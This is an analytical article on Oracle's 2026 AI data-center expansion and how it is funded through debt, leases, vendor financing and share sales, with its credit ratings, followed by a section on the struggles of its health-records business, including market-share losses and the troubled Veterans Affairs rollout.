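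Oracle has been adding chip suppliers besides Nvidia. In October 2025, Oracle and AMD announced that Oracle would install 50,000 of AMD's MI450 GPUs, starting in the third quarter of 2026. That is only about as many as one Abilene building holds, or a sixth of what Oracle delivered in the August quarter. At the October 2026 conference, Oracle announced that it would also use Google's TPUs, Cloud Watch reported. Google also rents out TPUs in its own cloud, so Oracle will be buying from a competitor.

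A second and third supplier should help Oracle when Nvidia's chips are scarce and strengthen its position in price negotiations. Offering other chips also suits customers who have already written their software for one of them. But software written for Nvidia's GPUs often needs a lot of work before it runs well on anything else. If a customer left, Oracle would have fewer possible tenants for a hall full of TPUs than for one full of Nvidia chips. Adding suppliers also doesn't help a campus that has chips on order but no electricity.

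### What a late site does to revenue

When an analyst asked about delays in Wisconsin and New Mexico, Magouyrk replied that large sites "don't all come online at once". He said a site due to start in January does not provide a gigawatt that month, because delivery takes many quarters. He added that the industry calls a plan that depends on every site being on time a "bad plan". *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026) gives the full exchange.

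A hypothetical one-gigawatt campus opens 250 megawatts at the start of each quarter and earns $13 billion a year per gigawatt. In a second version of the example, the campus opens two quarters late.

| Quarter | On time: capacity (megawatts) | On time: revenue | Late: capacity (megawatts) | Late: revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250 | $0.8 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | $1.6 billion | 0 | 0 |
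| 3 | 750 | $2.4 billion | 250 | $0.8 billion |
| 4 | 1,000 | $3.3 billion | 500 | $1.6 billion |
| 5 | 1,000 | $3.3 billion | 750 | $2.4 billion |
| 6 | 1,000 | $3.3 billion | 1,000 | $3.3 billion |

Magouyrk is right about single quarters, since the shortfall in any one of them is at most about $1.6 billion, or 8% of Oracle's revenue in the quarter to August. But it adds up to $5.7 billion over the first four quarters and $6.5 billion by the time the late campus catches up. Oracle would recover most of this at the end of the contract if the customer's term starts on delivery. Until then it would still have bills to pay, so the right to delay payments in New Mexico is valuable.

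Oracle also said the two sites would not change its revenue or profit guidance for fiscal 2027. This is very likely true but not very reassuring, because the fiscal year ends in May 2027. Wisconsin was never due to deliver anything before July 2027, and New Mexico could contribute at most five months of revenue from its first hall. A long delay at either site would hurt fiscal 2028, when Oracle's backlog timetable shows a large jump in revenue. Jackson Ader, a KeyBanc analyst whom Wheatley quotes, said investors worried that Oracle would have to wait longer for some of that revenue. He thought such problems would affect Oracle more than its larger rivals, which have more cash.

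### Is Oracle building fast enough?

Oracle delivered 850 megawatts and more than 300,000 GPUs in the quarter to August 2026. The capacity was almost three times the previous quarter's and 73% of the total for fiscal 2026. Oracle averaged only about 300 megawatts a quarter in fiscal 2026, so it has delivered at the faster pace for just one quarter.

Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts and pass 10 gigawatts in total by the end of fiscal 2028, in May 2028. If the count starts in September 2026, Oracle needs to add 1 gigawatt, the equivalent of nearly ten Abilene buildings, in each of seven quarters. If it starts in June 2026, the 850 megawatts already delivered count toward the target, and Oracle needs about 880 megawatts in each of the remaining seven quarters. September seems more likely. The two targets imply that Oracle had about 3 gigawatts when the count began. It has delivered about 2 gigawatts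 since June 2025, so a September start would mean it had about 1 gigawatt before then. A June start would mean it had almost 2 gigawatts, which looks high for a cloud business that was then earning about $13 billion a year.

In either case, Oracle has to deliver somewhat more than it did in its best quarter, seven quarters in a row. That seems possible given that Oracle has just tripled its pace, but finding the capacity will be difficult. Abilene has only about 200 megawatts left, and the other four large campuses are not due to open before January 2027.

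The August figures support Magouyrk's claim that Oracle has not concentrated its capacity in one place. Abilene provided about 270 of the 850 megawatts, and he said that none of the other four large campuses delivered anything. Nearly 600 megawatts must therefore have come from smaller or less publicized sites in the United States and abroad. To keep up the August pace over the two quarters ending in February 2027, however, these sites would have to provide even more, about 1.5 gigawatts in total.

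After that, new capacity has to come from the large campuses. Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, has a planned capacity of nearly 7 gigawatts across Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, according to The Next Web. New Mexico accounts for 2.45 gigawatts. If that campus were a year late, Oracle could still easily meet its fiscal 2027 guidance, but it would probably miss the 10-gigawatt target unless it found well over a gigawatt elsewhere.

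## How Oracle pays for the construction

Oracle's business does not bring in enough cash to pay for its data centers. In fiscal 2026 its operations produced $32.0 billion and its capital expenditure came to $55.7 billion, so free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. The year before, Oracle had almost broken even. The annual report from Oracle shows how the company filled the gap:

| Fiscal 2026 | Billions of dollars |
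| --- | --- |
| Cash from operations | 32.0 |
| Capital expenditure | −55.7 |
| Free cash flow | −23.7 |
| Dividends | −5.8 |
| New borrowing, after repayments | 36.9 |
| Short-term financing tied to capital expenditure | 3.3 |
| Convertible preferred shares | 5.0 |
| Sales of investments, after purchases | 3.8 |
| Employee share plans and other items | 1.0 |
| Increase in cash | 20.5 |

Most of the money came from borrowing, and Oracle borrowed more than it needed that year. It ended May 2026 with $31.9 billion in cash and securities, which it could put toward the next year's construction. Its main investment sale was its stake in the chip designer Ampere, which it cannot sell again. Oracle also kept paying dividends, in effect borrowing $5.8 billion to pay its shareholders.

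### Money from customers

In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle reported $23 billion of cash from operations, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Much of the increase came from roughly $10 billion that customers prepaid for chips. Oracle spent about $28.5 billion on capital expenditure, so its free cash flow was about minus $5 billion. Without the prepayments, it would have been about minus $15 billion.

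Prepayments count as cash from operations, so a dollar of prepayment raises free cash flow this year and leaves a dollar less to collect later.

Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027. It expects net cash capital expenditure, which deducts what customers have paid in advance, to be at most $70 billion. Customers would then have to prepay at least $20 billion to $25 billion over the year.

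Oracle's cash from operations already includes the prepayments, so subtracting net spending from it counts them twice. In the August quarter, $23 billion of operating cash minus $18 billion of net spending gives a surplus of $5 billion, which is overstated by the $10 billion of prepayments.

The guidance also implies that spending will slow. After the August quarter, Oracle has at most $66.5 billion left to spend over three quarters, an average of about $22 billion a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with its need to keep adding capacity at a record pace, unless customers supply more of the chips or suppliers wait longer for payment.

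### Money from suppliers and landlords

If a supplier delivers $1 billion of equipment and lets Oracle pay over three years, it is in effect lending Oracle $1 billion, an arrangement called vendor financing. The $3.3 billion of short-term financing in the table is probably vendor financing, though Oracle does not name the lenders. At the end of May 2026, Oracle also had $5.3 billion of unpaid bills for capital expenditure. Soon afterwards, it committed to buy another $19 billion of cloud equipment under five-year agreements.

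Vendor financing can make free cash flow look better even after Oracle has paid the supplier. If Oracle pays well after delivery, accounting rules can treat the payments as debt repayments instead of capital expenditure, so they would never reduce free cash flow.

Leases are a much larger source of funding, because the developers raise the money for the buildings. Oracle records the future rent as a liability once a lease begins, and at the end of May 2026 these liabilities came to $37.9 billion. Leases on buildings that are not ready stay off the balance sheet. Oracle had signed another $260 billion of these, twice what it owed its lenders. They run for 15 to 19 years, and most start by fiscal 2029.

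Oracle took on more than half of its $260 billion in lease commitments in a few months. TechRadar reported that the commitments reached $248 billion in November 2025, up 148% in one quarter. Spread over 17 years, $260 billion is about $15 billion a year, compared with the $3.4 billion Oracle's leases cost it in fiscal 2026.

The developers borrow from banks and other lenders, who expect to be repaid from Oracle's rent. These project loans are not Oracle's debt, but their price depends heavily on how much lenders trust Oracle to pay. *AI Patient Zero*, an article in a financial newsletter (Dubitsky, 2026), reports that the $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter in New Mexico recently traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. A lender selling at that price would lose about 10% of what it lent.

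Oracle's own long-term debt was worth 89 cents on the dollar in May 2026, but many of its older notes pay only 2% to 4% and would trade at a discount even if nobody doubted Oracle's ability to repay. Construction loans usually carry a floating rate, so a price of 90 cents is more likely to reflect doubts about the project or its tenant. Dubitsky calls that price near distressed, although traders usually call a loan distressed only when it falls below about 80 cents. The low price does not raise Oracle's rent in New Mexico, but it may well raise the rent on the next campus, because lenders will want a higher interest rate from the next developer.

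In one case, Oracle took on some of a landlord's risk by guaranteeing up to $3.3 billion of the landlord's borrowing until September 2026.

### Bonds and new shares

Oracle owed $129.5 billion at the end of May 2026, nearly all of it in bonds. It had sold $43 billion of them in fiscal 2026, and the fixed rates ranged from 4.45% on five-year notes to 6.85% on 40-year notes.

Oracle has years to repay most of its debt. About $30 billion is due by May 2030, and almost 70% of the total is due after May 2031. But Oracle will have to replace old debt with new debt at higher interest rates. For example, a $2.25 billion note that pays 2.80% matures in April 2027, and replacing it at 7% would cost about $95 million more a year.

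Selling new shares brings in money that Oracle never has to repay, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. In the August quarter Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares through an "at-the-market" program, in which shares are sold gradually through ordinary trading.

In February 2026, Oracle sold $5 billion of convertible preferred shares, which pay 6.5% a year and turn into ordinary shares in January 2029. If the share price is below about $160 at that point, an investor who put in $100,000 will get 625 ordinary shares. Those would be worth about $72,000 at $116 a share, the price at which Oracle sold stock in November.

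### The ratings and the price of insurance

On 9 July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Moody's rated Oracle one notch higher, at Baa2, with a negative outlook, which means a cut is more likely than a rise.

Many funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, so they would have to sell Oracle's if it were downgraded to junk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, puts Oracle's debt in a widely used Bloomberg index of US corporate bonds at $117 billion, more than that of any other non-financial company except Amazon. If Oracle lost its place in the index, funds that track the index would also have to sell its bonds.

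A further downgrade would barely raise the interest Oracle pays on its existing debt, because nearly all of it has fixed rates. Even if the margin on its $5.1 billion bank loan rose to the maximum, Oracle would pay only about $14 million more a year. The downgrade would hurt Oracle when it or its landlords needed to raise new money.

In a call on 13 July, S&P accepted that Oracle's credit measures were not investment grade at the time. It kept the investment-grade rating because it expected the AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years, and wanted to give the company time to prove this (quoted in Koharki, 2026, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*).

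S&P also said the rating could be at risk if Oracle's debt rises relative to its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of a year's cash earnings). The rating could also be at risk if Oracle doesn't produce positive free cash flow in 2028. Oracle now forecasts positive free cash flow only for the second half of fiscal 2028. If S&P meant the whole fiscal year, Oracle could meet its forecast and still miss S&P's condition.

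The price of credit default swaps, which insure Oracle's debt against default, is a more recent measure of its credit risk than the ratings. Koharki reported in September that five-year insurance cost more than 200 basis points, or 2% of the insured amount per year, a level last seen in the 2008 financial crisis. Dubitsky puts the price at around 300 basis points on 12 November, up from under 60 a year earlier.

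On the usual assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, a price of 300 basis points corresponds to a default risk of about 5% a year, or a little over one in five over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of swaps want a profit for bearing the risk, and lenders with a lot of money in Oracle's data centers may push up the price by buying swaps to protect themselves. Still, neither effect is likely to account for a fivefold increase in the price in a year.

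### The October targets and the November sale

On 28 October, the day after Ellison's speech, Oracle's executives presented a financial plan to investors at the same conference. They set targets for fiscal 2030 of at least $225 billion in revenue and an operating margin of at least 40% (Oracle, 2026). Maxson, the chief financial officer, forecast at least $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. Analysts had expected negative free cash flow that year, according to *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026).

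Under the plan, capital expenditure peaks in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then falls, which would by itself raise free cash flow a great deal. If capital expenditure dropped to $50 billion in fiscal 2029, Oracle would need $80 billion in operating cash flow to reach its free cash flow target, two and a half times as much as in fiscal 2026. If it dropped to $30 billion, Oracle would need $60 billion. Oracle could therefore reach the target by building less, but it would then have less new capacity to sell in later years.

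Oracle's revenue has to grow by almost 36% a year for three years to get from $90 billion in fiscal 2027 to $225 billion in fiscal 2030. It grew by 30% in the August quarter.

Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt. The cap excludes the refinancing of old debt and the $20 billion share sale that Oracle had already completed, according to *Oracle Surges 10%*, a Chinese report on the event (Cailian Press, 2026). Maxson called the new $20 billion the "final amount" for this round of investment. The cap applies to money from the capital markets, so it also excludes vendor financing, customer prepayments and leases.

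Almost at once, on 2 November, Oracle announced that it would raise the full $20 billion allowed under the cap, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). It sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous closing price of $130.67, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). It also sold $10 billion of notes in five series, at rates from 7.000% to 8.650%.

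Oracle will pay between $700 million and $865 million a year in interest on the notes, depending on how much it sold at each rate. That adds 15% to 19% to its fiscal 2026 interest expense of $4.6 billion. Even the lowest rate on these notes is higher than the rate on the 40-year notes Oracle sold in February. A general rise in interest rates may explain some of the difference, but the swap prices suggest that lenders had become more worried about Oracle in particular.

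The November sale also came earlier than Oracle had led investors to expect. In March, Oracle said it did not expect to issue more bonds in calendar 2026, and in June it again expected no more debt that year. Neither statement was a commitment, and the June plan did include raising about $40 billion during fiscal 2027. The two $20 billion sales match that total, so only the timing was a surprise. That is a reason to treat the four-year cap with some caution.

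Oracle's shares fell sharply after the announcement, according to *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026), which also questions the urgency of the sale. They rose about 6% the next day, which *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding* (Moadel, 2026) attributes to relief that the money was in place. Both reactions make sense, because Oracle no longer had to find $20 billion in a nervous market but had used up its entire fundraising allowance with three and a half years to go.

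By the eve of the investor day, Oracle's shares had lost about a third of their value in 2026 and about 60% since its previous investor event, in October 2025. A 10.7% rise on 28 October recovered only a small part of that loss. At a price 60% lower, Oracle has to issue two and a half times as many shares to raise the same amount.

Oracle's targets for fiscal 2030 revenue and earnings per share were the same at both events, so the fall seems to reflect investors' weaker confidence that it will meet them. Buyers in November paid 14 times the $8.10 a share that Oracle expects to earn in fiscal 2027, but only 5.5 times its fiscal 2030 target of at least $21 a share in adjusted earnings. Even allowing for a wait of almost four years, that is a low price for earnings that are supposed to more than double.

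### The case against the rating

Koharki, who teaches accounting at Purdue University, uses S&P's forecasts to ask why Oracle deserves an investment-grade rating before it has proved anything. S&P expects Oracle's revenue to rise by 239% and its debt by 412% from 2022 to 2028. Free cash flow falls by 32% over the period and is negative from 2025 through 2027. S&P described Oracle as a "show me" story and its AI infrastructure as a "no moat business", meaning one with no lasting advantage over competitors. It had also raised its estimate of Oracle's 2027 capital expenditure from $60 billion to $95 billion after talking to the company.

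He also finds an apparent inconsistency in S&P's forecasts, which have debt rising by 412% but interest costs by only 271%. Interest per dollar of debt would have to fall by more than a quarter while Oracle becomes a riskier borrower.

Timing could explain part of this gap. When a company borrows quickly, it has paid only a few months' interest on much of its year-end debt. Oracle's fiscal 2026 interest expense was 3.6% of its year-end debt but 4.1% of the average of its opening and closing debt. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole gap. The November notes, at 7% or more, have since strengthened Koharki's point about interest by making S&P's forecast look even less plausible.

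Dubitsky goes much further and thinks Oracle's rating is six notches too high. In December 2025 he warned that Oracle might become the largest company ever to fall from investment grade to junk. He argues mainly that the usual measures leave out most of what Oracle owes. He adds about $300 billion of binding leases and equipment purchases to $135 billion of debt, which puts leverage at 9.3 times earnings. He says an investment-grade company needs leverage of about three times earnings.

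The annual report contains enough information for a rough version of this calculation. Oracle's adjusted EBITDA, which also leaves out share-based pay and restructuring costs, was about $36.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The table assumes equal payments over 17 years for the leases that have not started. The discounted figure counts a dollar of rent due in 2040 as less than a dollar due today, using the 5.7% rate that Oracle applies to its existing leases.

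| What counts as debt (end of May 2026) | Billions of dollars | Multiple of adjusted EBITDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowings minus cash | 98 | 2.7 |
| Borrowings | 130 | 3.5 |
| Borrowings and leases already running | 167 | 4.6 |
| The same, plus signed leases that have not started, discounted | 331 | 9.1 |
| The same, with the full rent on those leases | 427 | 11.7 |

So Dubitsky's 9.3 is reasonable if all the signed leases count. (A stricter version would add current rent back to earnings, which lowers the 9.1 to about 8.4.) But the high multiples compare the rent on buildings that have not opened with the earnings from buildings that have. If Oracle reaches its fiscal 2030 targets, its operating profit will be at least $90 billion. The $331 billion, plus the $10 billion of notes from November, would then be 3.8 times operating profit, and a lower multiple of EBITDA. If revenue reached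 only $150 billion, at a margin of 30%, the total would be 7.6 times operating profit.

The calculation shows how much depends on future earnings, and that Oracle committed to the rent before it had them. It therefore can't show that Oracle's debt is too large today. Maxson promised that net debt would be below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA from fiscal 2029. The simplest version of that ratio was already 2.7 in May 2026, so Oracle may be counting some of its leases as debt too.

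Dubitsky also thinks Oracle should not count customer prepayments as cash from operations, where they made up nearly half of the August quarter's total, because its accounting treats them partly as loans from customers. He is right that including them makes the quarter look better than it was. But they are safer for Oracle than ordinary loans, because it does not have to repay them in cash as long as it delivers the computing.

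Dubitsky also argues that Oracle's leases last much longer than its customers' commitments, and that customers may have ways out of their contracts that Oracle does not have out of its leases. He stresses how much of the backlog depends on OpenAI. He estimates that if customers paid 75% of what they have promised, the AI build-out would fall about $172 billion short, and at 25%, about $514 billion short.

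These two estimates differ by $342 billion, about half the backlog, which is also the difference in what customers would pay. So Dubitsky seems to assume that Oracle loses a dollar for every dollar a customer fails to pay, without cutting its spending or renting the capacity to anyone else. That is too pessimistic, at least for campuses where Oracle has not yet bought the chips. But extending the estimates at the same rate implies that Oracle would only about break even if every customer paid in full. If that is right, the current contracts leave Oracle very little margin for error, and its profit would depend on renting out the buildings again after those contracts end.

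Dubitsky also sees a risk in Ellison's pledge to support the merger of the film companies Skydance and Warner Brothers. If Oracle needed to sell more shares while that pledge was also pushing down the share price, Dubitsky fears that each problem would make the other worse.

### Oracle's answer

On 20 November Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), the company included the November sale and its planned vendor financing in this funding. Oracle also said that delivery did not depend on further talks with vendors. Its shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

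Oracle has not published a budget to support the statement, but its accounts allow a rough check. In July S&P estimated that Oracle's cash deficit could widen to $42 billion, presumably in fiscal 2027. The August quarter was better than that, with a deficit of about $5 billion, or $20 billion a year. In billions of dollars, and assuming that Oracle refinances debt as it falls due:

| | With S&P's deficit | At the August quarter's pace |
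| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash and securities, end of May 2026 | 32 | 32 |
| Shares and notes sold since then | 40 | 40 |
| Free cash flow, fiscal 2027 | −42 | −20 |
| Dividends | −6 | −6 |
| Cash and securities, end of May 2027 | 24 | 46 |

Oracle has enough money to last through fiscal 2027 in both cases. The six months after that are harder, because it does not expect positive free cash flow until the half-year that begins in December 2027. If the deficit continued at S&P's rate, the deficit and dividends together would use up the remaining $24 billion by the end of November 2027. At the August quarter's pace, Oracle would still have more than $30 billion at that point.

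The better case is probably more accurate for fiscal 2027, since Oracle's operating cash flow is rising quickly as new capacity opens. But that case depends on further prepayments, and if a campus opened late, both the cash and the revenue would be delayed. Oracle also has a $10 billion bank credit line, which it had not used by the end of May, and it could suspend its dividend to save about $6 billion a year. It would be reluctant to do that because it lists dividends among its priorities, alongside keeping its investment-grade rating.

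Oracle can also afford its interest for now. Its credit line requires EBITDA of at least three times net interest. On the fiscal 2026 figures, the ratio would be about eight even after adding the interest on the November notes. Of the $40 billion Oracle has raised since June, $30 billion came from selling shares rather than borrowing, which makes its existing debt safer, whatever the effect on the share price.

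All this makes a default in the next year or two very unlikely, and Dubitsky's proposed rating, deep in junk territory, looks too harsh for a company with this much cash and so few repayments due soon. A downgrade to the top of the junk range is much easier to imagine. S&P says Oracle does not yet have the credit measures of an investment-grade company, so it could downgrade Oracle if it decided to stop waiting for them to improve. In the week of Dubitsky's article, S&P said it was keeping the rating, partly because of Oracle's commitment to investment grade.

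That commitment and the funding cap could conflict. If a large campus opened a year late, Oracle would have to find the missing cash. Selling more shares would protect the rating but break the promise of 28 October, and more vendor financing would keep the promise while adding to what Oracle owes. Oracle could also slow construction, but many of the leases would start anyway.

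## Oracle's health-records business

Oracle's health business needs far less money than its data centers, but Ellison's medical predictions depend on it more directly. The business's main product is electronic health record software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies and other medicines, sends it to the pharmacy and records each dose a nurse gives. It handles blood tests and scans in much the same way. It also stores the notes from every visit, books appointments and collects the details a hospital needs for billing.

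Hospitals pay for the software through a subscription or a license with annual support fees. They also pay the supplier to install it, and often to host it and add modules for particular departments. In September 2025, for example, New York State signed a $218 million contract with Oracle for a health-records system covering 24 psychiatric hospitals and more than 300 outpatient programs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health in the last 30 days*.

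A hospital that changes its health-records supplier has to move years of records, reconnect its laboratory and billing systems and retrain almost all its doctors and nurses, while still treating patients. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* reports that these decisions often take years. KLAS, which surveys hospitals about their software, also found that cost and staffing were the main obstacles for large hospital groups that had considered Epic but not switched (HIT Consultant, 2025). Because switching is so difficult, a supplier can keep unhappy customers for a long time and will struggle to win back any that leave.

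### Cerner and the lost hospitals

Oracle entered this market in June 2022 by buying Cerner, then the second-largest supplier to US hospitals, for $28.3 billion. It paid in cash, more than half of it borrowed. The purchase was very large for Oracle at the time, but the company spent about as much on capital expenditure in the August 2026 quarter. Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle Health debuts AI-powered EHR designed as a 'voice-first' solution* gives two reasons for the deal: to expand in healthcare and to bring more business to Oracle's cloud.

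About a quarter of US acute care hospitals used Cerner's software when Oracle bought it. Since then Oracle has lost ground to Epic every year. KLAS estimates their shares as follows:

| Year | Epic | Oracle (formerly Cerner) | Oracle's net change in hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 31% | 25% | |
| 2023 | 39% | 23.4% | Largest loss on record at the time |
| 2024 | 42.3% | 22.9% | −74 |
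| 2025 | 43.7% | 21.9% | −56 |

Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health’s market share throughout the years* puts Cerner's share at 25% in 2021 and 24.9% in 2022, so nearly all the decline has come since Oracle bought the company. Two large groups, Intermountain and UPMC, moved to Epic in 2023. But hospitals take so long to choose a records system that some of those that left that year had probably begun looking before the purchase.

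Oracle's smaller net loss of hospitals in 2025 probably wasn't an improvement, because only 164 hospitals chose a record system that year, down from 272 in 2024. The net loss equaled 27% of the deciding hospitals in 2024 and 34% in 2025. *US Acute Care EHR Market Share 2026* (Tate and Warburton, 2026) also reports that many Oracle customers were putting off a decision until the company's plans became clearer.

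Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* reports that, in KLAS's latest count, all but three of the hospitals Oracle lost in 2025 went to Epic. Cerner's old system, Millennium, had the lowest satisfaction score of any ranked product among large, midsize and small organizations alike. KLAS linked the continuing fall in satisfaction to repeated layoffs, reorganizations and changes of focus since Oracle bought Cerner. Of the Oracle customers KLAS sampled, 30% said Oracle was not part of their long-term plans, and another 35% said they might leave or "want to leave but can't".

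Losing 56 hospitals lowered Oracle's share by one percentage point, which implies a market of about 5,600 hospitals. Oracle still has roughly 1,200 of them, and at 56 a year it would take more than 20 years to lose them all. But if the 30% figure for customers who see no long-term future with Oracle holds across all its hospitals, about 360 may leave once they have the money and staff to switch.

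KLAS may be missing some of Oracle's new contracts, since Oracle has declined two years in a row to give it a list. The gap is probably largest among small hospitals, whose purchases attract little publicity. For example, Oracle (2026) announced in February that Hillsboro Health, a 25-bed hospital in Illinois, had decided to buy Oracle's software. Becker's Hospital Review's *7 Oracle Health updates in 30 days* counted at least 13 healthcare organizations that had moved to Oracle or announced plans to do so in 2025. Oracle has also completed a large installation in Nova Scotia, Canada, which a count of US hospitals would not include.

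None of this seems enough to reverse the trend. Only two US groups with more than ten hospitals chose a new system for their whole organization in 2025, and both picked Epic. The main gain KLAS found for Oracle was a specialty group with eight rehabilitation hospitals.

### The Veterans Affairs program

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 medical centers, is Oracle's most troubled health customer but could also be its most valuable. It hired Cerner in 2018 to replace its own aging record system. The first center switched in 2020, but only 17 had done so by September 2026, according to *Lawmakers to subpoena Oracle execs as EHR project costs rise* (Hughes, 2026).

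The VA halted the rollout in 2023 because of problems with the system and resumed it in 2026, planning to switch three to six centers at a time. If five centers switch every three months from now on, the VA will finish the rollout in about 2034.

The patient-safety problems go back to the first installation. One of the worst involved the "Unknown Queue", where the software sent orders it could not deliver to the right department. Doctors did not know their orders had failed to arrive. The VA's inspector general reported in 2022 that the queue had captured more than 11,000 orders and that a VA review had found 149 cases of patient harm.

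More Perfect Union's *Larry Ellison Wanted To Remake Veteran Healthcare. Veterans Are Dying* (2026) links the system to at least six deaths and more than 4,600 documented harms. One veteran died after his prescription was lost in the queue. VA clinicians and former Oracle employees told the outlet that major problems remained as the rollout resumed.

More Perfect Union is an advocacy outlet that campaigns against corporate power, and its total does not show how serious most of the harms were. The old system must have caused some harm too, so a fair comparison would need the rate of harm under each. But the inspector general's finding shows that a badly designed records system can injure patients, which matters because Oracle wants to automate more of what doctors do.

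In 2026 the VA also raised the contract's spending limit from about $10 billion to $27 billion without inviting competing bids. The new limit is nearly what Oracle paid for Cerner. *Subpoenas Served* (2026), by the Democrats on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, cites Sicilia's 2022 promise to Congress that Oracle would pay for the repairs itself. Whether the increase breaks that promise depends on how much of it pays for repairs rather than new centers.

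The committee held a hearing on the program on 2 September. Verma, the head of Oracle's health business, declined to attend, citing scheduling conflicts, and Oracle sent nobody else. The committee then voted 19-0 to subpoena Ellison and Sicilia. Mark Takano, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that Ellison had given $45 million to a political nonprofit that backed Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. The donation's timing does not show that it affected the contract. Sicilia testified on 19 November that Oracle's leaders had not influenced the negotiations (Oliverio, 2026, *Oracle leaders did not influence negotiations on overrun VA contract, CEO testifies*). The committee called Ellison to appear on 10 December.

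Republicans were angry too. Greg Murphy, a Republican from North Carolina, complained at the September hearing that Oracle wanted more money for a job it should have done a decade ago. (Oracle has owned the business for only four years, so some of that complaint belongs to Cerner.)

### How large is the health business?

Oracle does not report the revenue or profit of its health business separately. The best starting point for an estimate is Cerner's revenue of about $5.8 billion in 2021, its last full year as an independent company, or a little under $1.5 billion a quarter. Oracle has since lost hospital customers, but it may have raised prices and sold more to those that stayed. A reasonable guess for revenue in the August 2026 quarter is between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion.

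That would be 6% to 9% of Oracle's total revenue, and between a sixth and a quarter of the $7.4 billion from cloud infrastructure. Cloud infrastructure revenue was about $4 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of more than twice the health business's entire quarterly revenue.

Sicilia said on the September earnings call that Oracle's industry applications had grown more than 20% and that the health business was still accelerating, according to Wallstreetcn. Both claims could be true even though hospitals are leaving. Oracle's industry applications also serve banks, hotels and other businesses, and a hospital that signs with Epic usually keeps paying its old supplier until the new system is ready. Oracle may also be moving existing customers from licenses to cloud subscriptions, which would raise cloud revenue without adding hospitals.

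If the VA spent the extra $17 billion evenly over eight years, Oracle would receive a little over $500 million a quarter, about a third of the health business's estimated revenue. But the contract sets only a ceiling, and the VA can spend less.

### The rebuilt record

Oracle decided to write a new record system instead of gradually improving Cerner's. It launched the first version in August 2025 for clinics and doctors' offices, which have simpler needs than hospitals. The company expected to add the functions needed for hospital care by mid-2026, according to *Oracle Health launches new AI-powered EHR* in Becker's Hospital Review.

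The new system runs on Oracle's cloud, with an AI layer that reads the data already in Millennium. A clinic can use it while a nearby hospital stays on Millennium, and both see the same patient data. Oracle says doctors at some test sites began using it within hours and without formal training. Switching gradually avoids the most dangerous part of a normal installation, when an entire hospital changes over at once. But because the new system reads Millennium's data, customers will depend on Millennium for some time. Hillsboro Health, for example, bought the Foundation EHR, which appears to be Millennium under a new name.

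Doctors can use the record by speaking to it, for example to ask for a patient's latest lab results without searching through menus. Ellison told the October conference that when his son broke a leg, neither the surgeon nor the radiologist at Stanford could bring up the X-rays, so a systems specialist had to do it. In another of his examples, a doctor tells the system to raise a patient's dose of metoprolol, a heart drug, from 25 to 50 milligrams. The system repeats the order, adds it to the notes and summarizes the patient's prescriptions. Smith quotes Ellison's view that there should be "no training required" for any of this.

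The same voice software listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a structured note in the background, according to Hospital Management. In August 2026 Oracle added live dictation for notes that doctors write between visits or after their rounds. Clinicians remain responsible for reviewing and signing all notes. They save time only if checking a draft takes less work than writing the note, and tired doctors may approve mistakes.

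In September, Oracle extended the tool to US nurses, who can use it to search patient charts by voice and produce nursing summaries (Hughes, 2026, *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*). Oracle had made a patient portal generally available in August (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches EHR-Integrated AI Assistant for Plain-Language Records*). The portal, built with OpenAI's technology, explains medical records in plain language, marks text written by AI and cites its sources.

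On the September call, Sicilia announced a broader product called Magenta. He described it as a care system that goes beyond a health record by connecting treatment with clinical research, and said staff would use it mainly through AI. Later that month Oracle introduced a health record for cancer care, AI software for matching patients to trials, and a network for sharing health information. *Oracle Unveils New Oncology EHR With Embedded AI* (Kobus-McAllister, 2026) says the cancer record combines patient information with help on clinical decisions throughout treatment.

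Sicilia also claimed that the time needed to bring complex healthcare applications into use had fallen from a high double-digit number of months to a single-digit number. If this holds for large hospitals, Oracle will have removed much of what keeps customers from changing supplier, which would help it win hospitals from competitors but could also help its own unhappy customers leave. Sicilia did not say which customers had achieved the shorter time or how large they were. A 25-bed hospital is much easier to convert than a group of 20 hospitals, and beyond the software, staff still have to agree on how orders and routines will change.

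The evidence that the new tools work comes almost entirely from Oracle. Sicilia called the results of its AI products well proven, but the figures he gave on the call measured how often AI features were used, which was more than 150 million times in the quarter across all of Oracle's applications. High use may mean that people find the features helpful, or just that Oracle has put them throughout its software.

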